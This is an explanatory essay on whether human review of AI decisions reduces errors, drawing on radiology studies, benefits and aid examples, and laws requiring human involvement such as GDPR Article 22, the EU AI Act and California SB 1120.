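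Counting errors shows whether review helps only if all errors do the same harm. If a typical corrected error would have done harm *H* and a typical spoiled answer does harm *K*, review helps when *c* × *e* × *H* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*) × *K*, leaving aside the reviewer's time. With an AI error rate of 1%, the reviewer who catches 80% of errors and spoils 2% of correct answers corrects 80 errors and creates 198 in every 10,000 answers. Her work is still worthwhile if a typical corrected error would have done more than about two and a half times as much harm as a typical new one. That could easily be true if she finds missed cancers but causes some unnecessary follow-up appointments.

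A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI's "normal" reading brings a healthy woman back for more tests, but wrongly dismissing a warning may leave a cancer untreated. A hospital could therefore let one radiologist recall a woman whose scan the AI read as normal, but require two to dismiss an AI warning. This rule would bring more healthy women back for tests, so it makes sense only where the AI's warnings are right reasonably often.

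#### Overrides in hospitals

Reviewers in real hospitals have both succeeded and failed at catching AI errors on the same task. At the New York health system Northwell, researchers examined 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism that radiologists had read with an AI tool. The radiologists and the tool disagreed on about 2% of the scans. Specialists who reviewed these disagreements found that the radiologists were right in 88.7% of them, according to Respiratory Therapy, so the radiologists corrected nearly eight errors for each one they introduced. An earlier report, AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, put the share of disagreements in which the AI was right at 23%, which would lower the ratio to about three to one.

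The World Economic Forum opinion article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* uses the study to argue that people are valuable because they catch rare, hard cases. The disagreements between the AI and the radiologists support that. But they don't show how many clots both missed, so the share of errors that the radiologists caught is unknown.

In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, which covered 3,316 patients, the AI missed 23 clots and raised two false alarms, while the original radiology reports missed 60 clots and contained nine false alarms. If those reports had overridden the AI wherever the two differed, known errors would have risen from 25 to 69. Most of the clots that radiologists missed were in the smallest branches of the arteries, so the harm to patients may have been smaller than the count suggests.

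A third study, *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, found that the AI alone made 43 errors and radiologists alone made 29, but together they made seven. Of the AI's errors, 36 were false alarms, such as lymph nodes that it mistook for clots. A radiologist can check a false alarm quickly by looking where the AI has marked, but has to search the whole scan to find a clot that the AI missed. Sign-off should therefore work best when most of the AI's errors are quick for a person to check.

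### Reviewing fewer decisions

An organisation can send reviewers only the decisions where an error is more likely, would do more harm or would be easier to spot.

#### Only refusals

A benefits agency might let AI approve claims by itself but require a person to sign off on every refusal. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 claims and refuses 2,000. It gets 400 wrong, refusing 200 people who qualify and paying 200 who don't. The reviewer catches 80% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 2% of the correct ones.

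| Decisions reviewed | Number | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 320 | 192 | 128 |
| Refusals only | 2,000 | 160 | 36 | 124 |
| Approvals only | 8,000 | 160 | 156 | 4 |

Reviewing only the refusals achieves nearly all the benefit of reviewing every case with a fifth of the work, because errors make up 10% of refusals and only 2.5% of approvals. A weaker reviewer who caught 46% of errors would increase the number of errors by eight if she reviewed everything, but reduce it by 56 if she reviewed only refusals. Reviewing only refusals would also give her five times as long for each case.

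But nobody then looks for the 200 people whom the agency pays by mistake. That may be acceptable for small payments. In breast screening, checking only the scans that the AI labels abnormal, as Mitchell Katz proposed, would be dangerous because the most harmful errors are among the scans it labels normal.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a system for distributing humanitarian aid that follows a similar rule. The software ranks households and prepares a queue for a person to review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak has tested the system on an artificial population but has not yet trained it on real decisions. The rule protects people less than it seems to, because if the money runs out halfway down the queue, the households at the bottom get nothing even though nobody has refused them. To find households that the software had wrongly placed near the bottom, reviewers would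 also have to look at some of the low-ranked ones.

#### Samples

A reviewer who examines a random 5% of the 10,000 cases would expect to see 20 of the 400 errors. If she caught 80% of them, she would correct 16 errors but also change about ten correct answers to wrong ones, which is hardly worth the effort. Sampling is more useful for measuring the system. If careful checking found 20 errors in 500 cases, the AI's true error rate would probably be between 2.6% and 6.1%. An agency could repeat this check every month and return to full review if the rate rose.

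Sampling is closer to audit than to sign-off, because most decisions would take effect without anyone reviewing them. It suits decisions that the organisation can reverse. An agency can pay a wrongly refused claimant a month late, but a hospital can't undo a year's delay in treating a cancer.

#### Risk-based reading

MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each scan. The AI gave every scan a risk score. One radiologist read the scans with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists found more cancers in the AI group, with much less reading.

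The researchers also counted interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next, to check whether the system had found more cancers overall but missed more of the dangerous ones. Sánchez reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The ratio of 0.88 has a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support may have reduced interval cancers or raised them slightly, but a large increase is unlikely. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

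MASAI is the best evidence that an organisation can safely reduce human review by focusing it on higher-risk cases. But at least one radiologist still read every scan. The trial had no group in which AI read low-risk scans alone, so it doesn't show whether that radiologist was necessary. A hospital that wanted to let AI read those scans alone would need a new trial.

Risk scores can also hide errors, because a scan that the AI confidently but wrongly rates as low-risk gets the least human attention. A hospital could guard against this by sending a random selection of low-risk scans to a second radiologist without telling her why she received them.

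#### Disagreements

Another way to direct human attention is to have a person and the AI decide separately and send only their disagreements to a senior colleague. In the study of 3,316 scans, the AI and the radiology reports disagreed on 95. A specialist who settled those 95 correctly would have removed nearly all the known errors in both sets of readings. A person would still have to read every scan in full, so the design improves accuracy without saving much labour.

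*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* explores a less labour-intensive version, in which software predicts where a radiologist would disagree with the AI. Its data came from 10,569 patients at a Vietnamese hospital where radiologists used an AI tool to interpret chest X-rays. But the tool showed them its findings while they worked, so some of their agreement may have been automation bias. Software trained on such records could learn to skip the scans on which radiologists tend to accept the AI's errors. To avoid that, the hospital would need records of what radiologists concluded before they saw the AI's findings.

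## Where the law requires a human decision

Some laws require a person to take part in certain decisions, so a hospital may have to provide human review even if it finds that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Such a law may require only that someone is involved. It may also require that the person is competent and free to refuse, or that they keep the skill to do the work without AI.

### Loans, jobs and the word "solely"

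Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has restricted decisions made entirely by machine that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. As National Law Review explains, organisations may not use personal data to make such decisions unless the person consents or another condition applies, such as the decision being necessary for a contract. If the decision relies on consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

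The exceptions are narrower for health data. A European hospital that let AI clear mammograms without a doctor would probably need each woman's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Regulators can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 22.

The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender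 "draws strongly" on it.

A poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that it made no difference whether bank staff were involved. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judges relied on the German court's description of how bank staff worked and did not investigate it themselves.

Frequent agreement with an AI is also weak evidence that a reviewer approves its decisions without checking them. If the AI got 1% of decisions wrong and a careful reviewer caught every error, she would agree with it 99% of the time. A court would learn more by asking what she looked at and for how long.

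Article 22 does not specify how competent the person must be. Under guidelines that EU privacy regulators adopted in 2018, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to let AI alone make most significant decisions. They must tell the person affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and have a human intervene if asked. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, including health data, so the change helps lenders much more than hospitals. The maximum fine for a breach is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

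The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. The Act sets no qualifications for the person involved.

The British rule replaces human sign-off with appeal for most decisions, which lets a lender concentrate its reviewers' time on applicants who object. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 300 of them object, and it has 150 hours for review. It could spend less than a minute on every refusal or half an hour on each objection. But wrongly refused applicants who do not object get no review.

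In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. New state laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, which would give employers until 2027 to comply. As with the GDPR, a ban on decisions by AI "alone" raises the question of how much a manager has to contribute to the decision.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required human review when an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss or discipline someone. The reviewer would have had to examine the software's output together with other relevant information, such as personnel files. The penalty would have been $500 per violation.

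### Laws that ask for competence

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The state regulator can fine a health plan that breaks the rules, and a wilful violation is a crime.

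The law sets no minimum time for a review. But a doctor who approved refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did in 2022, could hardly claim to have considered each patient's circumstances. The ban covers denials, delays and modifications, so an insurer can apparently still use AI to speed up approvals.

Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Since July 2026 Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial made on medical grounds, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. However, an insurer could satisfy Arizona's rule on paper while showing the director the AI's answer first.

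California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement for a wider range of decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. The person involved must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business without such a person must tell people about the software and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and can be fined for each violation.

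This gives businesses a reason to employ a reviewer who meets the definition, because these rules then don't apply to the decision. The reviewer has to understand the software's output, but she doesn't have to be able to decide without it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing systems it classes as high-risk between the developer and the deployer. According to National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

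Article 14 tells developers how to design these systems. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

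Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. A deployer may be able to comply by having someone watch the system and step in when needed, if that is enough for the level of risk. The main exception is software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

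The Act does not define competence. A hospital could argue that a nurse who has completed the developer's training course is competent to oversee an image reader, even if she can't read a scan. A patient could reply that nobody can notice a wrong reading without that skill. The 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that effective oversight remains difficult to define and to test for.

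Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard, since even doctors trained to use AI followed its mistakes in a trial that Sánchez reviews. A developer could meet this part of Article 14 with an on-screen warning that leaves the overseer no better at spotting errors.

The Act's scope can also depend on who makes a decision. Nowak notes that it covers systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to assess people's eligibility for essential public assistance. A charity that ranks its own applicants with the same software may fall outside that category.

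#### What applies in December 2026

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to most uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

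The rules will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an old recruitment system indefinitely without coming under Article 26, as long as nobody significantly redesigned it.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 14 and several other requirements for regulated products if the law on those products gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. It cannot limit Article 26 this way, so a hospital would still have to choose competent overseers even if the Commission relaxed the design rules for its image reader.

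Developers and deployers already have a duty concerning AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

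Once Article 26 applies, a deployer who breaks it could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website. Competent oversight could then cost less than the fine, but only if regulators can show when a deployer's oversight was inadequate.

### Human judgement over weapons

The US Defense Department regulates autonomous weapons through an internal policy, Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before the armed forces use them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in an urgent case.

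Operators and commanders must have training in what the system can do and where it fails. The directive sets no penalty, so a breach would fall under military discipline and, if it involved an unlawful attack, the laws of war.

A commander may make the final decision and still contribute little judgement to it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers AI agents that are built on language models and combine reports from drones, radar and intercepted messages. A commander might tell such an agent to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent would decide which sensors to consult, how to reconcile conflicting reports and when it had enough evidence. The commander would then rely on the agent's account of the situation to decide whether to attack.

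Davidovic argues that some uses of these agents are therefore incompatible with the human judgement that international proposals on military AI require. She rejects a ban as unrealistic. Her argument is conceptual, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone with such systems. But she quotes a January 2026 US strategy that includes plans to use agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

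Commanders have always depended on officers who filter information for them, so filtering alone can't make their judgement worthless. But they can question an officer about what she left out and discipline her if she was careless. An agent could keep a record of the reports it discarded, but a commander who has seconds to decide would not have time to read it. The objection is therefore most serious where the agent's main advantage is speed.

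### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excludes drugs such as strong painkillers. A 2024 state law allows Utah's AI office to relax rules, on agreed conditions, for a company that wants to test a product.

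Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could handle that class alone. This review would reveal common faults but could miss rare ones. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2%.

The company took out malpractice insurance for the AI, so a harmed patient has someone to claim against. But the patient loses a chance for a doctor to notice a side effect or ask whether she still needs the medicine. That loss is small if she sees her doctor regularly anyway, but larger otherwise.

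The pilot shows that a state can treat human approval as a temporary safeguard and withdraw it as evidence accumulates. It is not evidence that AI can safely choose a first treatment, because a renewal continues a decision a doctor has already made.

### No duty to keep unaided skill

| Law or policy | What a person must do | Competence required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take part, unless an exception applies | Not specified in the article | In force |
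| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Review most decisions only on request | Not specified in the Act | In force |
| California SB 1120 | Make every refusal on medical necessity | A licence and competence in the clinical issues | In force |
| California privacy regulations | Analyse the output, if the business wants to avoid the other duties | Ability to interpret the output | Compliance due on 1 January 2027 |
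| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversee the system | Competence, training and authority | Not yet applicable |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Exercise judgement over the use of force | Training in the system | Defense Department policy |

None of these rules requires anyone to practise or pass a test without AI. The laws on medical necessity come closest, because they require a clinician who understands the case. But a doctor who had relied on AI for ten years would keep her licence, and an insurer could still treat her as competent unless somebody tested her.

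The US mammography rule requires continuing practice, but a doctor could meet it while always following the software's suggestions. Airline rules go further and require pilots to perform certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator. Lawmakers therefore have a precedent for requiring unaided practice, but it comes from safety training rather than from laws about who makes a decision.

The AI Act could come to be interpreted as requiring unaided skill. If competence under Article 26 means being able to recognise a wrong answer, a hospital whose radiologists had lost that ability would be in breach. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 26, which could recommend that overseers regularly take a test without AI where the work calls for it. This would be narrower than a general duty to preserve skills, which would also cover skills that organisations could safely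 let go.

### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial software, since a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and let agencies and developers shift responsibility to the staff who use it.

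In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending. The developer treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not examine how his score was produced. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed courts to use such scores if they came with written warnings about their limits, partly because judges could weigh other evidence and disagree with the software. The judge's freedom to disagree helped to justify the use of software whose workings neither the judge nor the defendant could check.

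Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan and could reject it.

This would stop an agency from assuming that a reviewer will catch errors. But the agency must also compare the algorithm with whatever it would replace. Nowak describes a programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest households. In its rural evaluation, the programme missed 53% of those eligible, but the government's options for choosing households by area would have missed 55% to 67%. A requirement to consider only the algorithm's failures could leave people with a worse method.

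Defenders of human decisions can reply that, even if reviewers catch few errors, a named decision-maker gives the person affected someone to challenge. Nowak, whose system ranks households for aid, wants the final decision to stay with "a human one can ask 'why?'", but accepts that oversight does not guarantee a good decision. A household refused aid can ask that person to reconsider because the records left out a sick child.

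The reply holds only if the person affected can find the decision-maker and the decision-maker can change the result. Existing laws vary in how far they ensure this. A Californian health plan that refuses a request for care must give the treating provider the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in the Act helps to make decisions about them, but not to name the person overseeing it. In the Loomis case, everyone knew who the judge was, but he could not explain the score.

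The reply also supports less human involvement than many of these laws require. An agency could let AI approve claims and make a named official responsible for every refusal. It could still meet Green's demand by testing whether the official's reviews correct more errors than they create. But a right to challenge decisions would not help a woman whose cancer the AI had missed, so a hospital also needs evidence that its screening works, whoever signs the result.
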